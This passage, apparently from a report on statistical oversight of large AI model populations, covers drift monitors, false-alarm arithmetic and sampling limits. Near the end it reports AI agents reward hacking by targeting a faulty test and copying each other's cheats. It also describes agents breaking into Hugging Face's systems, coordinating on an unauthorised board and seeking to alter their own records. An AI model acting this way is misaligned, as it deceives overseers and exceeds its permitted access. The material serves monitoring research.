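largest chance correlation ≈ √(2 ln p ÷ n)

For a million measurements on 1,000 networks, this is √(27.6 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.17.

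| Irrelevant measurements | 100 networks | 1,000 networks | 10,000 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 1 million | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 1 billion | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The number of networks affects the largest chance correlation far more than the number of measurements does. Going from a million measurements to a billion raises it by about a fifth, while using a tenth as many networks roughly triples it.

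The formula breaks down with very few networks, and chance can produce a perfect match. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) notes that for a fixed number of items, the largest chance correlation can approach 1 as measurements are added. In the TrojAI round with 12 training networks, a yes-or-no measurement no better than a coin toss would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching all the labels. Among a million such measurements, about 244 would match perfectly despite having no predictive value.

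Software that combines several measurements can find even stronger false patterns. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) used data on 90 people to predict the activity of one gene from 47,292 other measurements. A standard method picked 25 of these, and its refitted predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the real values. Even if all the measurements were irrelevant, the best single one would reach a correlation of about 0.49 by the formula above, and the best combination of 25 would do much better.

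Fan and colleagues therefore propose comparing any such result with the best result that the same amount of searching would find in unrelated data. They call a result a spurious discovery if it does not exceed the 90th or 95th percentile of the best results found by chance. Their method estimates this threshold even when the measurements are correlated, as they generally are in a neural network.

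A simpler safeguard is to test the measurement with the strongest correlation on networks that were not used in the search. By chance alone, a single measurement chosen in advance would typically show a correlation of about 0.03 on 1,000 new networks. If the correlation reached 0.17 again, the overseer could be fairly confident that it was real.

### Large samples with a small bias

Collecting more records reduces chance patterns but does not correct bias in the collection method. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, studied this with polling data from the 2016 US presidential election. *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, retells the main example. A survey gets answers from 2.3 million potential voters who match the electorate demographically and answer honestly, but the probability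 of responding is 0.001 lower for Trump's supporters.

A difference of 0.001 matters here because 2.3 million people are only about 1% of American voters. The response rates might be 0.95% for Trump's supporters and 1.05% for everyone else. If the electorate is evenly split, Trump's share in the survey will be 47.5%, which is 2.5 points too low. A random sample of 400 people has a typical error of the same size. But the usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers is less than a tenth of a point, so the pollster would be extremely confident in the wrong figure, which Meng calls the big data paradox.

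Meng's general formula for the error is

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × standard deviation of the answers

Here f is the share of the population in the data, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the data. In the example, ρ is about −0.005 and f is 0.01, which gives 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or 2.5 points. The number of records affects this result only through f, so two million records are much less reassuring if they cover 1% of the population than if they cover most of it.

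Meng asks whether to trust a 1% survey with a 60% response rate or a self-reported dataset covering 80% of the population. By the formula, the larger dataset has less bias unless its ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's.

Overseers often have large but unrepresentative datasets. A chatbot's operator may have millions of ratings, all from the small share of users who choose to give them. A lender learns about repayment only from people it approved. If those records form the baseline, a monitor will compare new data with a biased estimate of what is normal. Another year of records collected in the same way will make that estimate look more certain without reducing the bias.

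More measurements can cause a related problem. Standard methods for choosing a few relevant measurements assume that whatever those few leave unexplained is uncorrelated with all the others. Fan and colleagues consider this assumption nearly impossible to meet with tens of thousands of measurements, and cite evidence from Fan, Han and Liu that it may fail. If such a correlation is real rather than due to chance, collecting more records will not remove it.

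### How many records it takes to notice a shift

Suppose the measurements in the baseline are independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the average of one of them then rises by 0.3. An overseer who knows which measurement to watch needs 117 new records to detect the rise 90% of the time, with a false alarm on 5% of unchanged batches.

Without that knowledge, there are two common approaches. One is to test every measurement separately, using a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. The other is to combine all the new averages into one number:

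n × (average₁² + average₂² + … + average_d²)

If nothing has changed, this number is about d, give or take √(2d). The shift adds n × 0.3². Multiplying d, the number of measurements, by 100 multiplies the background variation by 10, so when d is large, n has to grow tenfold for the same shift to stand out.

| Measurements | Records needed with separate tests | Records needed with one combined test |
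|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 117 |
| 100 | 250 | 550 |
| 10,000 | 380 | 4,700 |
| 1 million | 500 | 46,000 |

Separate tests do better here only because the whole shift is in one measurement. If the same total shift is spread over a hundred measurements, each rises by 0.03. Separate tests then need about 2,400 records, while the combined test still needs 550. The best choice therefore depends on what kind of change the overseer expects, which is a problem when the monitor is meant to catch unexpected changes.

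More measurements can also make the task easier. If all hundred rise by the full 0.3, the combined test needs only six records, because every measurement adds evidence.

The same is true of telling two classes apart. Suppose sound and faulty networks differ by 0.3 standard deviations on each of many independent measurements, and the two classes are equally common. The best possible classifier is wrong 44% of the time with one measurement, 7% with a hundred and 0.1% with four hundred. If only the first measurement differs, the error stays at 44% however many others the overseer adds. In practice the error may rise, because a classifier trained on limited examples will partly rely on the irrelevant measurements.

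Adding a dimension can make it possible to separate groups of points that no straight line could separate. For example, no straight line separates the exclusive-or inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0 from 0, 0 and 1, 1. If the hidden unit h2, which is 1 only for the input 1, 1, becomes a third coordinate, then x1 + x2 − 2·h2 equals 1 for the first two inputs and 0 for the others, so a plane can separate them. This is a large part of why networks use so many activations, and why a linear probe can work on them.

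A plane can separate any 12 networks into two groups, however they are labelled, if there are at least 11 measurements of each network and the points are in general position. A perfect result on the training networks is therefore weak evidence until the classifier has worked on other networks.

### Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a deployed network receives, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a lender starts advertising to students. The simplest monitors track each measurement separately. Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues point out in *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (2020) that these monitors miss changes in how measurements relate to one another.

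Suppose the exclusive-or network has been receiving 0, 0 and 1, 1 equally often, and then starts to receive 0, 1 and 1, 0 instead. Each input is still 1 half the time, so a monitor that tracks each input separately reports no change. Yet the network's output has gone from always 0 to always 1. Tracking every relationship directly takes a lot of computing and runs into the curse of dimensionality. The usual method has three steps:

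1. Reduce each record to a few numbers. In this example, the network's own output is enough.
2. Test whether each of those numbers is distributed as it was in the baseline. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the value at which the two sets of records differ most. If 40% of baseline scores are below 0.5 but 65% of new ones are, the gap there is 0.25.
3. Correct for the number of tests. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by ten and uses 0.5% for each test. (An overseer who tests many networks faces the same problem again.)

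In 2018, Rabanser and colleagues tested ways of comparing high-dimensional data with a baseline. They altered datasets of handwritten digits and small colour photographs by adding noise, rotating images or removing some of the images in one class. The table gives the share of altered datasets that each method detected.

| Numbers tested | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
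| All the original pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| 32 combinations that keep most of the variation | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| An image classifier's ten output scores | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |

The classifier's own scores worked best, and a deployed classifier already produces them. Testing each number separately with the Bonferroni correction worked about as well as testing all the numbers together. Joint tests take much more computing on large samples, and Rabanser and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these tests lose sensitivity as the dimension rises.

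Average detection rates hide large differences between kinds of drift. Twenty images were enough to detect a shift that removed nearly all the variety and left only zeros, but faint noise went undetected in 90% of trials even with 10,000 images. Reducing the data to a few numbers can also make a shift undetectable, because many different inputs give the same numbers. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that anyone could construct a shift that their method would miss, and they do not offer the method as protection against attackers.

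A sensitive detector also detects changes that do not matter. The training and test sets of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, are supposed to be alike, but the method detected a difference between them. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a direct comparison of the sixes in the two sets gave a result that would occur by chance less than once in a billion tries. The difference had no worrying effect on the classifier.

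This gets worse as records accumulate. A rise of a hundredth of a standard deviation in one measurement, which hardly anyone would care about, becomes detectable with about 117 × 30², or 105,000, records. A chatbot with ten million conversations a day would therefore show statistically significant drift almost every day.

### Watching for lost accuracy

More recent methods are designed to raise an alarm only when the network has become less accurate. This is easy if the right answers arrive promptly, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan is repaid.

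One solution is to train a second model to estimate where the first goes wrong. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan do this in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024). Their second models were poor at estimating the size of an error, but often good enough to sort records into likely and unlikely mistakes. The monitor counts the likely mistakes and raises an alarm when their share rises clearly above the baseline. The test accounts for continuous checking, so looking at the results every day does not cause more false alarms.

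The monitor was tested on US census data. Each classifier learned from one state's 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then made the same prediction for other states and later years. The monitor detected 48% of the cases in which accuracy had fallen, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average estimated error detected 1%. Missing about half of the harmful changes is a serious weakness, although the test counted even a slight fall in accuracy as harmful. The guarantee on false alarms assumes that the second model does not start flagging more correct answers as mistakes once the data change.

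*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a monitor that measures disagreement instead. D3M trains a network whose last layer can produce many slightly different sets of answers, all plausible given the training data. These answers are expected to differ more on data the network has not learned to handle. Suppose a batch has ten patients, and three alternative sets of answers differ from the network's usual ones on one, two and no patients. The highest disagreement is 20%. Repeating this on many baseline batches shows what is normal. If 90% of those batches stay below 30% and today's batch reaches 50%, the monitor raises an alarm.

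The next table gives detection rates on data where accuracy is known to fall, with each monitor set to allow false alarms 10% of the time. "Classifier scores" is a version of the approach that did best in 2018. Detectron is an earlier method that also uses disagreement.

| Data | Records per batch | Classifier scores | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 10 | 13% | 24% | 38% |
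| | 50 | 46% | 82% | 69% |
| Photographs, newly collected | 10 | 7% | 37% | 40% |
| | 50 | 12% | 83% | 74% |
| Tissue slides, other hospitals | 10 | 16% | 97% | 89% |
| | 50 | 87% | 96% | 99% |

On the photographs, the older approach did hardly better than its false-alarm rate. Detectron often did best, but it needs the original training data and further training while the network is in use, which a hospital may not be able to provide. D3M needs neither, but it requires careful tuning, and its results varied a lot between runs, especially on the heart disease records.

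Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, with a network that predicted whether patients would die within 14 days. The network was trained on data collected before 2018. In later years its accuracy barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When a network trained on adults aged 18 to 52 had to assess more and more patients outside that range, its accuracy fell and D3M detected the decline. A hospital would want this behaviour. But D3M only works if the network has the special last layer from the start, so the hospital group could not simply add D3M to forty networks bought from suppliers.

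No method can detect every loss of accuracy without using the right answers. If a recession makes the same kinds of applicants less likely to repay their loans, the application forms may look exactly as before. The network's scores, its estimated errors and its disagreements would not change, because they all depend only on the forms. To detect the change, the lender has to find out whether at least some of the loans were repaid.

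Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few right answers with many guesses by another model. In its basic form, their estimate is

error rate = rate according to the guesses + (true rate − guessed rate, on the checked records)

Suppose the other model judges that a chatbot got 20% of 150 unchecked questions wrong. People then check ten more answers and find three wrong, while the model counts two. The corrected estimate is 20% + (30% − 20%), or 30%. This estimate is right on average even if the other model judges badly, though bad judgments make it noisier. The monitor raises an alarm when even a cautious estimate of the error rate since deployment exceeds the baseline by more than a chosen tolerance.

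They tested this with one checked record and 15 unchecked ones at each step. The table gives the step at which each event occurred.

| | Photographs | Language model answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| True error passes the limit | 600 | 280 |
| Alarm, using checked and unchecked records | 760 | 500 |
| Alarm, using checked records only | 800 | 530 |

A monitor that used no correct answers never raised an alarm about the photographs during the test. Using the unchecked records made the alarms come only 5% or 6% earlier, so most of the benefit came from having some correct answers. A better judging model helped more than the unchecked records did. The alarm about the language model came at about step 509 with the weakest judge and about step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

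The limit on false alarms holds for any kind of drift, but only if the checked records are a random sample. A lender that checks only the cases people complain about brings back the bias that Meng described, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Both this method and the one from J.P. Morgan track an average since deployment, which makes them slow to detect problems in a network with a good history. Suppose the error rate has been 10%, the tolerance is 5 points, and the rate jumps to 30%. The average would take a third as long as the network has already run to pass 15%, so after three good years the delay would be another year. Restarting the average every month would shorten the delay, but each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm.

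Rarely used networks are even harder to monitor. By step 500, the language-model test had used 8,000 records, 500 of them checked. A specialised network with a thousand cases a year would take eight years to produce 8,000 records. The overseer could pool records from several networks fine-tuned from the same parent, which would reveal a shared problem sooner but could hide a problem in only one of them.

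## Setting alarm thresholds and samples for a million networks

A false-alarm rate that is tolerable for one network can produce far more false alarms than true ones when an overseer checks a million. Suppose a check catches 99% of faulty networks and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones, which is better than most of the TrojAI detectors did. In the invented population, it would catch 99 of the 100 faulty networks but also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 sound ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be true.

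Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any base rate b, catch rate c and false-alarm rate f:

share of alarms that are true = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Here the share of alarms that are true is 0.000099 ÷ (0.000099 + 0.009999), or 0.98%. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate f would have to be about 0.000099, or roughly 1 in 10,000, which is about as small as the base rate. Raising the catch rate to 100% would add only one true alarm. Adding sound networks lowers the share further, and *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that it falls towards zero as a population grows while the number of real targets stays small.

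Published test results often hide this, because researchers include far more faulty cases than an overseer would meet. In one experiment in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the AI agents' runs failed, and at least 97% of the detector's alarms were true. The detector caught 63% of failures at a 10% false-alarm rate. At those rates, a quarter of its alarms would be true if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be true if 1% failed. At the invented population's base rate, about 1 in 1,600 alarms would be true.

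The share of alarms that are false also depends on how closely the harmless cases resemble harmful ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. About 12% of its alarms would be true if all the harmless cases were ordinary, but only 4% if all were chosen to resemble attacks.

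Some checks can't reach a low false-alarm rate at any threshold. An AI reviewer that scores networks from 1 to 10 for suspiciousness might give a 10 to 0.5% of sound ones. Even if the overseer acts only on 10s, a million sound networks would produce 5,000 false alarms. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes this point about coarse scores in general.

A second check can greatly reduce false alarms if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Running another check of the same quality on the 10,098 flagged networks would then keep 98 of the 99 true alarms and only 100 of the 9,999 false ones. But an unusual design that causes an error in the first check may well cause one in the second.

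### Correcting for a million tests

Bonferroni's correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm among a million networks to at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. It flags a network only if a sound one would produce such a result at most 5 times in 100 million.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that this is often stricter than necessary. Someone who screens thousands of candidates can accept a few mistakes as long as most of the list is right. Their method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged items that are false, counting the share as zero when nothing is flagged. With a limit of 5%, it works like this:

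1. Calculate each network's p-value, the chance that a sound network would score at least as high.
2. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the last rank i at which the p-value is no more than 5% × i ÷ the number of tests.
4. Flag the network at that rank and all those before it.

Their own example is a trial of two heart-attack treatments that made 15 comparisons. These are the five smallest p-values.

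| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |

Bonferroni's correction accepts three differences and the newer method accepts four. The fourth was the difference in deaths, which the trial's doctors had emphasised.

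The guarantee is an average over many repetitions, so any one list may contain a larger share of mistakes. Benjamini and Hochberg proved it for independent tests. According to *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, it also holds for positively correlated tests, and a stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli covers more general kinds of dependence. *A web application for the design of multi-arm clinical trials* describes how that version divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For a million tests, the divisor is 14.4.

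All these corrections miss some faults. Suppose the scores of sound and faulty networks follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that one threshold catches 99% of faults with a 1% false-alarm rate. Moving the threshold then gives these average results.

| Rule | Faulty networks caught, out of 100 | Sound networks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% false-alarm rate | 99 | 9,999 |
| 1 in 10,000 false-alarm rate | 82 | 100 |
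| Benjamini–Hochberg, 5% | 55 | 3 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, 5% | 29 | 0.1 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 25 | 0.05 |

The right rule depends on what happens after an alarm. If the overseer withdraws flagged networks without further review, a hospital could lose a sound diagnostic tool, and it may be worth missing 45 faults to avoid that. If an alarm only leads to further review, a limit of 5% is needlessly strict. A Benjamini–Hochberg limit of 50% would catch 81 faulty networks and flag about 81 sound ones.

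### Checking the same networks every day

A check that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 sound networks produces about 100 false alarms each time it runs on a million networks. If it runs daily and each day's mistakes are independent, it produces about 36,500 a year.

Repeating an ordinary test as data accumulate produces too many false alarms, even for a single network. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tried to detect changes in AI models that grade other models' answers. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated at every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, and in 67% of such runs on a second dataset.

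Sequential tests avoid this by treating the evidence as a series of bets. Suppose a network normally gets 10% of its answers wrong, and the overseer wants to know if that has risen to 30%. The overseer starts with an imaginary €1. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 3 (30% ÷ 10%), and each right answer multiplies it by 0.78 (70% ÷ 90%). If the error rate is still 10%, the bet is fair:

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1

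If the bets are fair, the chance that the stake ever reaches €20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the overseer looks. This follows from a theorem called Ville's inequality. If the error rate has risen to 30%, the stake grows by about 17% per answer on average and soon passes any threshold. The threshold has to be higher for a large population.

| Alarm when the stake reaches | Chance of ever raising a false alarm, per network | False alarms in a million sound networks | Answers needed to detect the rise |
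|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | at most 5% | at most 50,000 | about 20 |
| €10,000 | at most 1 in 10,000 | at most 100 | about 60 |
| €20 million | at most 5 in 100 million | at most 0.05 | about 110 |

The last row, Bonferroni's correction for a million networks, requires between five and six times as many answers as the first. A busy chatbot can supply these fairly easily, but a network with one checked answer a week would need more than two years. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, mentions a version of false-discovery control for this kind of evidence that works under any dependence between tests. With a 5% limit and 100 networks flagged, each flagged network would need a stake of €200,000 rather than €20 million.

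In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) built a sequential test that raises an alarm for a change in the data only if the error rate rises by more than a chosen tolerance. They tried it on a digit classifier with images that were blurred, scribbled on or moved sideways. Only moving the digits consistently raised the error rate enough to set off the alarm. The test needs correct labels for some of the data, though they can arrive late.

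The bets above assume that any rise was there from the start. To catch a rise that begins later, the overseer can start a new test every day, but then a false alarm is eventually certain. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a result that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, where δ is each test's false-alarm limit. With δ at 1 in 10,000, a million networks could produce an average of up to 100 false alarms a day, as many as the simple daily check.

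Li's betting test raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged runs and caught a subtle change in the grader 97% of the time. An older method, carefully adjusted to limit false alarms, caught it 8% of the time. The gap was smaller on the second dataset, where the detection rates were 83% and 40%. Ordinary thresholds can also produce too few alarms. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, found that when successive checks mostly reuse the same data, the real false-alarm rate per check can be orders of magnitude below the intended one, so the detector misses changes it could have caught.

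The guarantee also depends on how the data behave. If errors come in bunches, perhaps because one customer asks ten similar questions, one bunch can multiply the stake many times even though the long-run error rate hasn't changed. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, ran a related test on forecasts of quantities such as electricity use, traffic and weather. If the test's assumptions had held, at most 7 of 135 runs should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. Some of those alarms may have reflected real changes, but the complete system also raised an alarm in all 60 runs on artificial data with no drift, because its own adjustments had made its scores depend on one another. An overseer should therefore run any such monitor on data from a quiet period and count the alarms before trusting its stated false-alarm rate.

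### Inspecting a sample

The overseer could inspect a random sample thoroughly instead of running a quick check on every network. If a share p of the population is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen networks are all sound is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when n × p is about 3, so if all n networks are sound, the overseer can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons who report an operation with no complications so far, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995).

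Ruling out a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 inspections that find no fault. A specialist who inspected one network each working day would need about 136 years to do this, and more than 4,500 years to inspect all million networks.

| Networks inspected | Faulty networks that could remain if all are clean | Chance of finding any of the 100 faulty ones | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
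| 300 | 10,000 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 26% | 0.3 |
| 30,000 | 100 | 95% | 3 |
| 300,000 | 10 | almost 100% | 30 |

Sampling works very well for detecting common faults. If 1% of the networks had a fault, inspecting 300 would almost certainly reveal it. But inspecting 30,000 networks, or 3% of the total, finds only about 3% of the faulty ones, so it would typically leave 97 of the 100 in use. The table also assumes that inspection never misses a fault. If it misses half of them, the overseer needs twice as many inspections for the same assurance.

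The same arithmetic applies to tests of a single network. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a network gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts, that shows only that its rate of harmful answers is below 0.57%. At that rate, a chatbot with ten million conversations a day could still give 57,000 harmful answers daily. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the test would have a 59% chance of finding none.

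Measuring the risk of failure can reveal more than counting failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so, and extrapolated from the riskiest prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 10 prompts produces a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 100 with probability 10⁻⁴. The method assumes that the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the probability for the riskiest prompt would be 10⁻² among 1,000 and 10⁻¹ among 10,000.

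When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did. It probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor, because prompts without the trigger may not get gradually closer to activating it. Producing examples of rare behaviour for study is also difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways of training a network to generate them, and no earlier method did better than sampling until some examples appeared and then fine-tuning on them.

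Sampling also limits how strict an alarm threshold can be. To show that a check flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 sound networks, the overseer has to run it without a false alarm on about 30,000 networks known to be sound. Confirming Bonferroni's threshold for a million networks would take 60 million sound networks, about 20 times as many networks as Hugging Face lists. The overseer would instead have to assume that the scores follow some shape, such as a bell curve, and that assumption is hardest to check for the most extreme scores.

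### When relatives share faults

The rule of 3/n treats each inspection as a separate piece of evidence. Networks from the same family may have the same faults, so inspecting many of them can add less than it seems to. Survey statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of networks inspected in each family, and r is the correlation between networks in the same family. r is 0 if networks in the same family are no more alike than networks from different families, and 1 if every family is either entirely faulty or entirely sound.

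Suppose the overseer picks 15 of the 500 families at random and inspects all 2,000 members of each, for a total of 30,000 inspections. If r is 0.1, the effective sample size is 30,000 ÷ (1 + 1,999 × 0.1), or about 149.

| Correlation between relatives | Effective sample | Fault rate ruled out if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 1,429 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 149 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 10% |

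The formula was designed for averages, so it gives only a rough figure for a count of zero and may exaggerate the loss. The overseer can avoid nearly all of the loss by inspecting 60 randomly chosen members of each of the 500 families. Those 30,000 inspections are worth at least as much as 30,000 unrelated ones, because any fault shared by a whole family is sure to turn up. This requires knowing which family each network belongs to, but most uploaders don't name a parent.

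Nobody seems to have measured r for rare, serious faults, but it may be high for ordinary traits. When Horwitz and colleagues estimated networks' truthfulness scores from those of related networks, the estimates correlated with the real scores at up to 0.885.

Shared faults also make some of the overseer's work easier. A random sample of 30,000 will probably include about three of the 100 faulty networks. If all 100 inherited their fault from one ancestor, tracing the family tree from those three could lead to the other 97. This method won't find the others if the faults arose independently.

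Counting alarms by family can make a weak check useful. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a family of 2,000 sound networks produces about 20 false alarms, and rarely more than 35 if the alarms are independent. A family of the same size that contains all 100 faulty networks would produce about 118 alarms, of which 99 are true. By focusing on that family, the overseer would raise the share of alarms that are true from 1% to 84% without changing the check. But if the faulty networks were in 100 different families, each family would have only about one extra alarm, which nobody would notice. False alarms can also cluster by family, so a sound family with an unusual design might stand out too.

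Repeated tests of one network raise a similar problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined safety results published by AI developers and found that some counted repeated attempts at the same task. Thirty attempts at one task are not thirty independent trials, and a reported rate of 0% means little unless the developer states how many trials it ran.

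### Cheating that spreads between agents

All the arithmetic so far assumes that whether one network has a fault doesn't depend on what other networks are doing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, a November study by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School (Vaid, 2026), shows how badly that assumption can fail. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code aimed at the faulty test in order to pass it.

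Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with the same weights throughout. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents each ("network" here means a group of connected agents). Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, but not whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

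Checking each agent alone would miss this because all 256 have the same weights, so an inspector would be testing the same network 256 times and would see a low rate of cheating each time. If each agent had a 2% chance of cheating, with no influence on one another, about four of the 191 agents that were free to choose would cheat, and the chance of 57 (30%) cheating would be practically zero. A rate measured on isolated agents therefore doesn't predict the rate in the group, however large the sample.

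The comparison of 44% with 2% is weaker evidence of cause than it looks, because agents with cheating neighbours may have differed in other ways, such as the problem they were working on. Vaid's experiments that changed only what agents saw are more convincing. There are also only 12 groups, so if the correlation r within a group were 0.1, their 2,292 free agents would count as about 115 independent ones.

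Cheating did not always spread. When the groups moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 attempts and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one bad test, so it is unknown how often this happens in ordinary use.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop others from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings worked better. When honest agents in the groups of 256 posted messages about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.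 An alarm about one agent may therefore come too late unless it reaches the others before they build on that agent's work.

Vaid recommends testing agents where they can see one another's graded work, so the unit to sample is the group. Showing that fewer than 1 group in 100 goes wrong would take about 300 groups tested without a failure, or 76,800 agents at 256 per group. The result would apply only to groups connected in the same way.

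## Getting the alarms read by AI systems and by people

When a check flags about 10,000 of the million networks, someone has to decide what to do about each one. At 15 minutes each, this takes about 2,500 hours, or nearly a year and a half of one person's work. Only 99 of the alarms are true, so the reviewer spends about 25 hours for every real fault. Fifteen minutes may be enough only to look up the supplier and rerun a test. At one working day per flagged network, the job would take one person 46 years.

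The obvious answer is to let AI systems do the reading. Three investigators tried this on a large scale in the summer of 2026.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company let in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI didn't have to publish so much detail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives these figures.

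| | |
|---|---|
| Agents that used an unauthorised message board | about 1,200 |
| Agents that joined the attack | about 700 |
| Messages and files on the board | over 70,000 |
| Transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | about 1,300 |
| Time on OpenAI's premises | six days, over three visits |
| Computing credit, supplied free by OpenAI | about $400,000 |

In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, an opinion piece for Semafor, Albergotti (2026) compares the transcripts to 10,000 typical novels. If a novel has 90,000 words, one person reading full time would need about 34 years to read them all. This estimate is probably too low, because METR describes many transcripts as millions of tokens long.

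The investigators therefore used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, as readers. By the last visit OpenAI allowed them to process 400 million tokens a minute, fast enough to get through 10,000 novels in about three minutes. They ran twelve searches of the transcripts, which worked roughly like this:

1. The investigators chose a question, such as whether any agent had thought of alerting a human.
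2. The model went through every transcript, listed the relevant passages and rated each from 1 to 5.
3. Another AI agent read the top-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, looked up their context and wrote a summary.
4. The investigators read what they could of the summaries and checked selected passages themselves.

The search about alerting humans returned ten passages, and between three and six of them were real examples. The agent did not go on to tell anyone in any of them. Three people working by hand could not have established this in six days.

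But the AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The analysis was shorter than the original text, but the investigators still could not fully check it. One AI reader left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Results also depended on the wording of the question. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their own records under a narrow definition, compared with about 50% under earlier, looser ones.

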